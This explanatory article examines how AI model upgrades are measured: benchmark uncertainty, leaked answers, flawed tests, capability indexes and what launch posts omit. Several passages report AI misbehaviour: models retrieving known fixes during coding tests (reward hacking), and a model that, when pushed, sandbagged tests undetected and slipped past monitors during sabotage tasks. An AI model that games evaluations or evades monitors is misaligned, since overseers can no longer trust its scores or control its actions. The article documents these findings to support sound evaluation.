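|---|---|---|
| 990 independent trials | −0.9 to 7.9 | 9.4 to 18.2 |
| 66 tasks, unpaired | −7.0 to 14.0 | 3.3 to 24.3 |
| 66 tasks, paired, correlation 0.5 | −4.3 to 11.3 | 6.0 to 21.6 |
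| 66 tasks, paired, correlation 0.9 | −1.3 to 8.3 | 9.0 to 18.6 |

Every method supports the lead over Fable 5 but not the lead over Opus 5. The size of the lead over Fable 5 is less certain than the simple formula suggests.

More attempts at the same tasks would not help much. Under the same assumptions and with a correlation of 0.5, a test with 66 tasks and 15 attempts at each can reliably detect a true gap only if it is at least about 11 points. Unlimited attempts would lower that to about 10. Miller suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions, based on a calculation that detecting a 3-point gap takes about 969. That figure is an error, because the calculation's stated assumptions give about 730. Hardly any agentic coding test is as large as Miller suggests, because each task takes so much work to write and so long to run.

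Anthropic reports standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points for Terminal-Bench-Science, about double those for Terminal-Bench 4.0. It attributes most of the uncertainty to the tasks, since a given model nearly always solves or nearly always fails most of them. But Anthropic also apparently calculated the errors differently, counting tasks on Terminal-Bench-Science and trials on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The simple formula, which uses only the score and the number of trials, would give 1.6 to 1.9 points for Terminal-Bench-Science. The smaller errors on Terminal-Bench 4.0 therefore don't make it the more precise test. Even with the larger errors, Fable 5.1's 27.9-point gain over Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench-Science is clearly real, with an interval of roughly 15 to 40 points.

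### Reading many rows at once

A 95% interval will miss the true value one time in 20, and a launch table has many rows, such as the 14 in the Fable 5.1 card's summary table. If two versions were equally good and the rows were independent, there would be a 30% chance that at least one of the 14 rows showed a statistically significant gain for the new version. A common correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of rows. With 14 rows, a gap has to exceed about 2.9 standard errors, instead of 1.96, to count as significant.

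The number of rows that improved is also evidence of a real gain. Fable 5.1 scored higher than Fable 5 in 12 of the 14 rows. If the two versions were equally good, a count that high would occur less than 1% of the time. However, developers choose which rows to include, and this table leaves out the comparisons on FrontierCode and DeepSWE, where Fable 5.1 scored lower. Including them makes the count 12 of 16, which would happen by chance about 4% of the time.

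Choosing the best effort level after seeing the results has a similar effect. If a model were equally good at five effort levels and each score had an error of 1.6 points, the highest score would be about 1.9 points too high on average. This matters little if a developer treats both versions the same way, but it can distort a comparison with a rival that reports only one level.

### Computing resources and time limits

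Scores on agentic tests depend partly on the capacity of the computers used to run them. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* compared the same Claude model's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six settings, from strict enforcement of each task's recommended memory and processor allowance to no limits. The model scored 6 points higher with no limits than under strict enforcement.

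Under strict enforcement, the system shut down a container as soon as it exceeded its allowance, and 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. Tripling the allowance cut this to 2.1%, but the score barely moved because the model would have failed most of those tasks anyway. Raising the allowance further added almost 4 points, as the model could now use methods that had previously run out of memory. In one task, fitting a statistical model, some AI models begin by installing a large collection of data-analysis software, which works only with plenty of memory. Others write the mathematics from scratch and can succeed even with little.

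The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems. Anthropic advises skepticism about any lead of less than 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their setups.

Time limits can have a similar effect, although Anthropic did not measure its size. A version that generates text faster gets more done before time runs out, so a gain in speed can look like a gain in ability. Anthropic's engineers also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, probably because busy servers respond more slowly. The longer limits in Terminal-Bench 4.0 reduce these problems. On ProgramBench, Anthropic dropped the usual six-hour limit, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those of testers who kept it.

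### Different harnesses

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro in Anthropic's results, as listed by R&D World (2026). *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an article by Jain from the coding-tool company Cursor, reports 87.1% for the same model on the same test in Cursor's standard harness. The 18-point difference is larger than the 11-point gain Anthropic measured between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Most of the difference disappeared when Cursor stopped the model from looking up answers.

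When companies' models are compared, the harnesses often differ too. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the Claude models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol ran in OpenAI's Codex. This is a fair test of the products, but it doesn't separate the effect of the weights from the effect of the harness.

The grader can affect a score as much as the harness does. For DRACO, a test of research reports, Anthropic replaced the original AI judge because it was no longer available. The test's makers had found that changing the judge can move scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the models' ranking. Comparing an old version's published score with a new version's score from a different judge would therefore be meaningless.

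Testers also sometimes skip tasks. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure trouble. A model that solved 70% of the 477 could have scored from 67% to 71% on the full set.

### Leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified was the standard coding test in launch posts for about 18 months. OpenAI built it in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 problems from an earlier test and keep the 500 that seemed sound. OpenAI has since stopped reporting scores on it and urged other developers to do the same. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: models had seen some of the answers during training, and many of the hidden tests were defective.

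The problems come from public projects, so the original fixes are in the kind of text that developers collect for training. To find out what models had memorized, OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns, and another model to judge how much they revealed. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly from a short hint, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited a problem description and its fix from the problem's ID alone. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting that the problem statement never mentioned, and the model's reasoning showed that it had recalled the setting from the project's release notes.

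OpenAI did not estimate how many points this added to a typical score. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a 2024 study of two older coding tests that gives a sense of how large the effect could be. Models did 32% to 62.5% better on the problems most similar to their training data than on those least similar. Ganhotra also points out that developers know about the risk. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic added footnotes about memorization to their SWE-bench scores and continued to publish the scores.

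Leaked test answers are a particular problem when comparing versions, because the newer model's training data is usually more recent and so more likely to contain them. Mythos 5.1, whose training data runs to June 2026, scored 91.3% without tools on ArXivMath, a set of problems drawn from research papers posted that month. Anthropic had not checked for overlap and said it could not rule out contamination.

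A model can also look up the answer while taking the test. Cursor had an AI auditor read 731 attempts by Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro problems. In 63% of the successful ones, the model had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. It usually found the fix on the public web, and sometimes in the project's history, which the test files still contained. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the tester did not intend.

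Cursor then removed the project history, blocked most internet access and ran the tests again. Jain gives the results for three successive Claude versions on SWE-bench Multilingual, all at max effort:

| Model | Standard harness | Strict harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 76.3 | 76.1 | 0.3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 84.8 | 80.5 | 4.3 |
| Opus 4.8 | 91.2 | 82.0 | 9.1 |

The two upgrades together added 14.8 points in the standard harness but 6.0 in the strict one, so about 60% of the apparent gain came from access to the web and the project history. The gain from version 4.7 to 4.8 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.6, which is too small to distinguish from noise on 300 problems.

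These figures may overstate the cheating somewhat, because blocking the internet also stops a model from reading documentation, which human programmers also do. Cursor also has a commercial interest, since it promotes its own benchmark as an alternative. But it published an unfavorable result for its own model, Composer 2.5, which lost 20.7 points on SWE-bench Pro in the strict harness, more than any other model in the study. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from project histories.

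Private tests are harder to leak but also harder to check. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal test called Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. As Ganhotra notes, the company disclosed nothing about what the test contains or how it vetted the tasks. Without the number of tasks, readers can't calculate a standard error for the 4.6-point gain.

### Defective hidden tests

OpenAI's other reason for retiring SWE-bench Verified came from an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some hidden tests required a particular implementation that the problem statement never mentioned. The tests for one problem looked for a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used any other name failed. Other tests checked for features that the problem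 statement didn't describe. For example, one problem came from a code change that fixed three bugs, but its statement described only one.

About 82 of the 500 problems are flawed. If all of them were impossible, no model could score above about 84%. But Fable 5 scored 95.0%, according to R&D World, so it must have passed at least 57 of the flawed problems. It could have inferred the missing requirements from the surrounding code or remembered the original fixes, and there is no way to tell which from the score.

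OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. Five months later it retracted that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. Its AI-assisted review found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable as stated.

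If a defect makes every model fail a task, the score slightly understates real progress but doesn't favor any model. Other defects can create a false gain. The engineers who reviewed SWE-bench Pro found that 9.4% of the tasks had tests that checked too little to reject some incomplete fixes, which means a model version that stops work early would lose no points on those tasks.

Defects in a benchmark can also make a newer model look worse than it is. Fable 5.1 scored 2.5 points lower than Fable 5 on DeepSWE, and it lost some points for valid solutions that were more thorough than the hidden tests allowed. Anthropic doesn't say how many there were or whether it reviewed Fable 5's failures in the same way, so it's unclear whether they explain the drop. With only 113 tasks, a difference of that size could also be chance.

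Testers can repair some of these problems. Anthropic excluded 34 of the 200 tasks in ProgramBench because, in each of them, the original program failed more than a tenth of the hidden tests. It also had experts correct the statements of 31 of the 71 problems in CritPt, a physics test. Such repairs make a test fairer, but scores on the repaired version are not comparable with older scores on the original.

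### Training aimed at the test

Even if no benchmark tasks leak into the training data, a developer can raise a score by training a model on thousands of practice problems in the benchmark's format, such as a bug report, a repository and a set of hidden tests. Only some of what the model learns will be useful outside that format. Anthropic and OpenAI do not disclose how closely their training tasks resemble the benchmarks, so it is unknown how much of a gain is specific to the format.

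A high score can have more than one explanation, and adding more questions to the same test can't show which is right. Reynolds (2026) gives an example from legal tests in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*. A high score is consistent with good legal reasoning in general, but also with the narrower skill of answering legal questions from a supplied text. Both explanations predict the same result on the test and differ only on work that the test leaves out.

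One way to look beyond a coding test is to ask whether a project's maintainers would accept the model's patches. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each patch.

Maintainers don't always agree, so METR also had them review human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before. They approved only 68% of these, and METR used that figure as the baseline for the AI patches. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the automated tests. The models' acceptance rate was 24 points below their benchmark score, with a standard error of 2.7. Some of the rejected patches were untidy or ignored the project's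 conventions, while others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the bug.

When comparing versions, it matters whether the benchmark score and the rate at which maintainers accept patches rise together. The acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, but with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only the models that had led the field at their release, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The benchmark overstated the upgrade from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. Opus 4 passed the automated tests on 60 of 95 problems, up from 51, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches. The benchmark understated the next upgrade, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which passed only three more problems than Opus 4. Most of its improvement was in code quality, which the tests did not measure.

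METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can revise a patch after review, and better instructions might have fixed many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models might get different results. FrontierCode scores code quality in an attempt to close the same gap.

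### What would a fair comparison hold fixed?

A fair comparison would give both versions the same tasks, harness, instructions, memory, time limits, internet access and grader. The instructions matter because, as Jain reports, telling a model to keep working without stopping led to more attempts at reward hacking. Testers would run the two versions side by side over several days so that slow servers affected both equally. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), describes one such arrangement, in which CAIS runs every model in a uniform setup.

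The versions would also run at the same effort level or, for a customer with a fixed budget, at the same cost per task. The tester would choose the benchmarks beforehand and publish the result for each task. Task-level results allow a paired comparison and show changes that an average hides, such as ten tasks newly solved and ten newly failed. Ganhotra would require every published score to come with an audit trail that includes known defects, the checks for leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks.

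Developers tune a harness to a particular model, so using the same harness for both versions may put the version it wasn't tuned for at a disadvantage. Testing both versions in both harnesses would separate the effect of the model from the effect of the harness, but would take twice as many runs.

Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 comes fairly close to this standard. It used the same harness, the same effort level and 15 attempts per task for each version. But Anthropic had adjusted the safeguards between the versions, and these can interrupt legitimate work. The Mythos scores, which are largely free of that difference, rose from 45% to 61%, a gain of about 16 points, compared with about 14 for Fable.

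## How is progress tracked when the tests keep changing?

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. GPT-6 Astra was already at or near the maximum on three tests when OpenAI launched it, so later models have almost no room to score higher on them. Test makers also release new versions, such as FrontierCode 2.0, whose scores don't match the old ones. And developers drop tests that are no longer informative. Anthropic didn't run its automated tests of AI research skills on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had already beaten the best human scores on many of them.

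Because the tests keep changing, two versions of a model released a year apart may have few scores in common. Adding up gains from different tests doesn't solve the problem, because 10 points on an easy test and 10 points on a hard one represent different amounts of progress. Researchers address this by estimating the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models at the same time.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

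The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, which resembles item response theory, a technique from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams.

Each model has an ability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

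1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Its score rises quickly with ability around that point and flattens out near 0% and 100%.

The slope determines how quickly the score rises. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two tests, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so a model needs about 35 more points of ability to go from 20% to 80%. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, and the same improvement takes only about 13 points. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models whose ability is close to its difficulty, but over a narrower range.

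An invented example shows how the method connects models that never took the same test. Suppose an old test has a difficulty of 140, a new test has an unknown difficulty, and both have a slope of 0.1. Only model B took both tests.

| Model | Old test | New test | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not run | 140 |
| B | 88% | 27% | 160 |
| C | not run | 50% | 170 |

Model A scored 50% on the old test, so its ability equals that test's difficulty, 140. Model B scored 88% on the same test, which puts its ability 20 points higher, at 160. B scored 27% on the new test, which puts it 10 points below that test's difficulty, so the new test's difficulty must be 170. Model C scored 50% on the new test, so its ability is also 170, 30 points above A's.

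The example also shows why a saturated test is of little use. On the old test, Model C would score about 95%, and a successor with 5 more points of ability, at 175, would score about 97%. On the new test, the same gain in ability would raise the score from 50% to 62%.

However, Model C's position depends on B's score. If B had been unlucky on the new test and should have scored 32%, the test's estimated difficulty would fall to about 167.5. C's estimated ability would fall with it, even though C was not retested. C's successor would fall by the same amount, so the gap between them would stay at 5 points.

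A real index has many more such links. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. A computer adjusts every ability, difficulty and slope together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the actual ones. Ho and colleagues didn't give the computer release dates or figures for computing power, but the estimated abilities of the leading models still rose roughly in a straight line over time, and the ranking broadly matched users' experience. This suggests that the method measures something real.

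The formula determines only how the models and tests compare with one another, so Epoch has to choose a scale. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Twenty points is therefore the gap between two leading models released about 14 months apart.

Some choices in Epoch's method matter more as scores approach 100%. The current version of its index treats a perfect score as 99.9%, because the statistics can't handle exactly 100%. On a test with ARC-AGI's slope, 99.9% corresponds to an ability 33 points above the test's difficulty, while 99% corresponds to 22. Tim H (2026) criticizes this sensitivity in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. Epoch limits the problem by including a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%.

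The index also inherits the faults of its benchmarks. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch published verdicts on four benchmarks in October 2026 and found three flawed. It had too little information to judge another four. The weighting is somewhat arbitrary too. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would give it about twice the influence without adding any data.

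### Anthropic's internal index

Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which includes results from tests that it doesn't publish. When Anthropic introduced it with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the calculation covered about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. The Fable 5.1 card gives these scores:

| Model | Index | 95% interval | Benchmarks |
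|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 159.46 | 156.30 to 165.46 | 97 |
| Opus 5 | 160.73 | 157.35 to 167.11 | 64 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 161.98 | 158.20 to 169.00 | 46 |

To get the intervals, Anthropic repeated the calculation 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. An interval shows how much a model's score depends on the choice of tests. This differs from the standard errors in launch tables, which mostly reflect luck within a single test.

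The three intervals overlap heavily, and each model's score is uncertain by more than the 2.5 points that separate Mythos 5.1 from Mythos 5. This doesn't mean the two models are equally good. A bathroom scale that may be off by five pounds can still show which of two people is heavier, because the error is the same for both. Each of Anthropic's recalculations used one set of benchmarks for all the models. If a set left out tests on which recent models do well, all three scores would tend to fall together.

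The published figures suggest that the scores moved together. For all three models, the interval extends almost twice as far above the score as below it, as it would if the whole scale were stretching and shrinking. The gap between Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5 would range from about 1.9 to 3.5 points in favor of Mythos 5.1 if their scores moved in perfect step, and from about −4.6 to 10.2 if they moved independently. The actual range is probably somewhere in between, partly because Mythos 5.1 has results on fewer than half as many benchmarks as Mythos 5. The card doesn't report how often Mythos 5.1 came out ahead in the 100 recalculations, which would settle the question.

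Epoch's public index can now be used to estimate the probability that one model is more capable than another. In November 2026 it switched to a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for each model and their probabilities. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra has a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Fable 5.1.

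The intervals are wide mainly because hard tests are scarce. In April, Anthropic found that most of the benchmarks in its data were below Mythos Preview's level. When a model does well on nearly every test, its scores can't show whether its ability is slightly or far above the level of the hardest ones.

Comparing Anthropic's internal scores with Epoch AI's public ones is a mistake, even though both scales put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. The two indexes use different benchmarks, and few tests and models link their results. Anthropic also describes only one fixed score, while Epoch has two, so a one-point difference may not mean the same thing on both scales. The order of the models can differ too, although the gaps are too small to mean much. Opus 5 is 1.3 points ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's index, while Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5, was 0.9 points ahead of Opus 5 on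 Epoch's.

Comparing scores from different dates on the same index can also mislead, because new data changes the old estimates. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. By late October Fable 5.1 had risen to 166, and by November Astra had risen to 169, although neither company had changed its model.

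### Was an upgrade bigger than usual?

A trend line helps distinguish an unusually large improvement from steady progress. Analysts plot the scores of record-setting models against their release dates, fit a straight line and check how far a new model's score lies from it. Epoch finds that the record score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The rate for non-reasoning models was 6 points a year.

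The table compares that rate with the gains from five upgrades. All the scores come from one version of Epoch's data.

| Upgrade | Days between releases | Gain | Gain expected from the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | 70 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Opus 4.7 to 4.8 | 42 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Opus 4.8 to 5 | 57 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | 49 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | 77 | 2.4 | 3.0 |

Most of the gains from individual upgrades are no bigger than the uncertainty in the index, because Epoch's 90% intervals for these models extend roughly 2 to 3 points on each side. The index is more informative over a longer series of upgrades. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's models gained 7.8 points in 210 days, compared with the 8.1 points expected from the trend.

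The result also depends on which models the analyst includes in the trend line. Fable 5 came out 12 days after Opus 4.8 and scored 4.8 points higher. That is a huge jump for 12 days, but Fable 5 belonged to a different class of model, which Anthropic had been developing alongside the Opus models.

A model well above the line may reflect a one-time jump, after which progress returns to its old pace and later models lie on a parallel line higher up. Or progress may have sped up permanently, in which case each new model will lie further above the old line than the last.

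In April 2026, Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview by comparing its models' rate of progress before and after a chosen point. The later rate was 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on which of three earlier models marked that point. Anthropic said it didn't know whether the faster pace would continue. By September it had scores for several newer models, and Mythos 5.1 was above the old trend line by about the same margin as the others. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had been a one-time jump. The April ratios accurately described the data, but projecting them forward would have greatly overestimated the later versions.

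Ho and colleagues tested an automatic version of this check on simulated years of benchmark results. When the pace of progress suddenly doubled, the method detected the change within two to three months, given a realistic amount of noise. But when progress was steady, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They recommend using it only to flag cases for further investigation. When they applied it to real data, it showed progress speeding up by a factor of 1.95 around April 2024, just below their threshold of 2.

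Fable 5.2, the latest model to stand out, scored 174 on the public index in November 2026, 5 points above the previous record, GPT-6 Astra's 169. At the normal rate of 14 points a year, the record would have risen from Fable 5's 162.5 in June to about 168 by the day Fable 5.2 was released. That would put Fable 5.2 almost 6 points ahead, or about five months of progress. The real lead is probably smaller, because the revisions that raised the scores of Fable 5.1 and Astra by 2 or 3 points may have raised Fable 5's too. Bogaart and colleagues also place Fable 5.2 above the earlier trend but caution that it is a single data point.

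OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later, and it is about level with Fable 5.2 at the top of the index. Fable 5.2's score is less likely to be a fluke now that a second company has a similar one. Scores from later models will show whether this is another one-time jump or the start of a faster trend.

### Time horizons

Readers can't tell what a model can do from an index score of 174. METR's measure, the time horizon, is easier to interpret. METR records how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. If a model completes most 10-minute tasks, half of the two-hour tasks and hardly any of the day-long ones, its time horizon is two hours. The two hours are the time people need, and the model may finish in a few minutes.

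In METR's original data, time horizons doubled about every seven months, and possibly every four months from 2024. Ho and colleagues found that their ability scores predicted time horizons well, with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit. By their formula, a year of progress at the frontier multiplied the time horizon by about 7.6, so it doubled roughly every four months. The two measures use different data and largely agree, so neither trend is likely to be an artifact of one set of tests.

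However, the measure works only if the testers have tasks long and hard enough for the model to fail. When METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 before its June release, it used 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved, and METR couldn't establish an upper limit. METR would have needed more hard tasks, which take a lot of work to build because people have to attempt them too. It still judged the model to be roughly on trend, based partly on information from Anthropic.

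Three months later, METR used only three tests of its own on Mythos 5.1. It relied more on a questionnaire, an interview with an employee and Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks. Its summary in Anthropic's card gives no time horizon. It describes the model as likely to be more capable than the public models of the time, but below expert level in research judgment.

### What a single number hides

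A single score works as a summary because models that are good at one kind of test are usually good at others. However, Ho and colleagues found exceptions in their 2025 data. Claude models did better than their overall ability predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Some Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

The differences can be as large as the gain from an upgrade. When Lee compared the two leading models of September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was 2 points ahead of Fable 5.1 overall. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167. A programmer who chose by the overall score would have picked the weaker model for programming. The same may be true of the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested new models on 206 tasks in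 11 fields, from chip design to law. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering.

Anthropic's CoBench test gives a model a copy of the company's code, logs and internal messages from a past date and asks it to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse on it than Opus 5, even though Mythos 5.1 has a higher index score. Anthropic suspects the gap is partly an artifact, because Mythos 5.1 tended to investigate for less time and employees found it somewhat more useful for such work.

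METR's three tests of Mythos 5.1 suggest that models do better on work with a clear score. The model did best in a competition to train a small language model quickly, where every attempt produces a number to improve. METR called its result markedly better than those of Fable 5 and Opus 5, but thought Anthropic might have trained its models on similar tasks. Mythos 5.1 remained below expert level on an open-ended research report and a test of judging conceptual arguments. Most benchmarks need answers that a computer can check, so an index built from them probably gives too much weight to the kind of work at which models are improving fastest.

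Epoch tested six models on 11 tasks from its own employees' work, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles, and graded the results by the standards it applies to staff. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the grading criteria. Besides training aimed at the test, they give two reasons why benchmarks can make models look more useful than they are. Test makers often design benchmarks to separate new models from old ones instead of comparing models with people, and they favor tasks that are easy to grade.

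Epoch repeated the exercise in November with Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met Epoch's standard for employees. Fable 5.2 scored about 8 points higher on the index than Fable 5.1, more than half a year's progress at the usual rate. A pass-or-fail verdict can't show improvement below the passing mark, so the newer models may well have done better work, but an employer who needed finished work would still have had to correct it.

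## How are users told what has changed?

To find out how a new version differs, customers can read the launch post, which is meant to sell the model, or the system card, which contains most of the unfavorable findings and can run to more than 300 pages. They get much less information when a developer later changes a model without changing its name.

### What launch posts leave to the system card

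OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The launch post lists 40 test results for Astra, most next to scores for GPT-5.6 Sol, three Claude models or Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Astra did better than Sol on every test with scores for both. OpenAI called it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model," but in the post's tables it ranked fourth of six on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, behind all three Claude models.

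There is less evidence for "most aligned." Only one of the six alignment results compares Astra with a rival model. On OpenAI's own test of unsafe behavior during computer use, where lower is better, Astra scored 2.4% and Fable 5.1 scored 9.5%. The other five compare Astra with Sol or give a figure for Astra alone.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is mostly about safety, and its tests of harmful requests compare Astra with earlier OpenAI models. These comparisons help customers upgrading from Sol, but not those choosing between companies.

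Both documents report one important regression, which is that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. OpenAI's monitoring systems read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. The launch post covers the regression in one paragraph near the end. The card lists it as one of seven main findings and gives more detail. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. A company about to give the model access to its code would probably want those details.

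Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.2 followed a similar pattern. The launch post opens with achievements, such as formalizing the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The product page lists 14 benchmarks, and Fable 5.2 or its counterpart, Mythos 5.2, beats the previous version on every one. For three of them, two on cybersecurity and one on protein design, the page gives scores only for Mythos 5.2, which most of its readers can't use. Anthropic explains in a footnote that on one of these three, CyScenarioBench, models from different companies worked on different tasks, so Mythos 5.2's 76.3% isn't comparable with the 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber.

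The page labels the scores that don't come from a model's highest effort level, such as Fable 5.2's score on the Remote Labor Index, where it ran at high effort.

The product page also promises that the model "questions and verifies its own work." In the system card, Anthropic reported "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" when biologists used Mythos 5.2 for research. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, the model cited papers of only superficial relevance and overestimated how new its ideas were. A scientist who read only the product page would miss this warning. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a model can check code by running it but can't check the originality of a research idea that way.

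Anthropic also uses its cards to report regressions. The Fable 5.1 card says the model was less honest under pressure and handled one-off harmful requests somewhat worse. The Fable 5 card says some responses to people discussing suicide and self-harm got worse. Anthropic largely fixed this in its own chat application by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. A business that builds a product on Fable 5 writes its own system prompt, so it doesn't get the fix automatically.

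### Where testimonials replace tests

Launch posts also quote customers, usually companies that had early access. Anthropic introduced the quotations for Fable 5 by saying that these customers had run their own tests. Readers rarely see the results. In the Astra post, an executive at Cognition reports state-of-the-art performance on an internal benchmark but gives no score, and an engineer at the trading firm Jane Street does the same for the firm's coding tests.

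Legal work is the clearest example of a testimonial used in place of a test. None of the 40 results in the Astra post comes from a dedicated legal benchmark. The post's evidence on legal work is a quotation from Harvey's head of applied research, who found that Astra approaches it "the way a discerning lawyer does." Anthropic had published Fable 5.1's scores on Harvey's own benchmark two days earlier, so it was possible to report a score.

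Testimonials can describe qualities that benchmarks miss, such as whether a model's reports are easy to follow. But the developer chooses which ones to print, so disappointed customers are unlikely to appear. Testimonials can also shape news coverage. TechRadar took its headline on Fable 5.2, *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’*, from a line of praise.

### Which product did the tests measure?

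Even an accurate score may come from a version of the model that customers can't buy. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench without production safeguards, but the version sold to customers refused to write proof-of-concept attacks, which is roughly the skill the test measures.

Differences between the tested model and the public product can also make the product look less safe than it is. OpenAI ran its main tests of harmful requests and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) without the classifiers that protect the public version, to see whether the model behaves well without them. With the classifiers, the product should do better than the model did in those tests.

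The same name can also refer to slightly different models. A footnote in the Astra launch post says the GPT-5.6 Sol in its tables is the version in the programming interface, the Codex coding product and ChatGPT Work. The version in ordinary ChatGPT conversations is "slightly different," but OpenAI doesn't explain how.

With Fable 5.2, part of the gap exists because some requests go to older models. Opus 4.8 answers requests flagged for cybersecurity, and Opus 5 answers those flagged for biology. Opus 4.8 dates from May 2026, so a customer whose request is flagged for cybersecurity gets none of the improvements made since then.

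Customers see different results depending on where they use the model. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic's own apps switched models automatically and showed the user which one had answered. The main programming interface blocked the request by default and returned a reason, and developers had to set up the switch themselves. On Fable 5.2's product page, Anthropic still tells developers to configure it. Two businesses can therefore send the same request to the same model, and one will get an older model's answer while the other gets an error.

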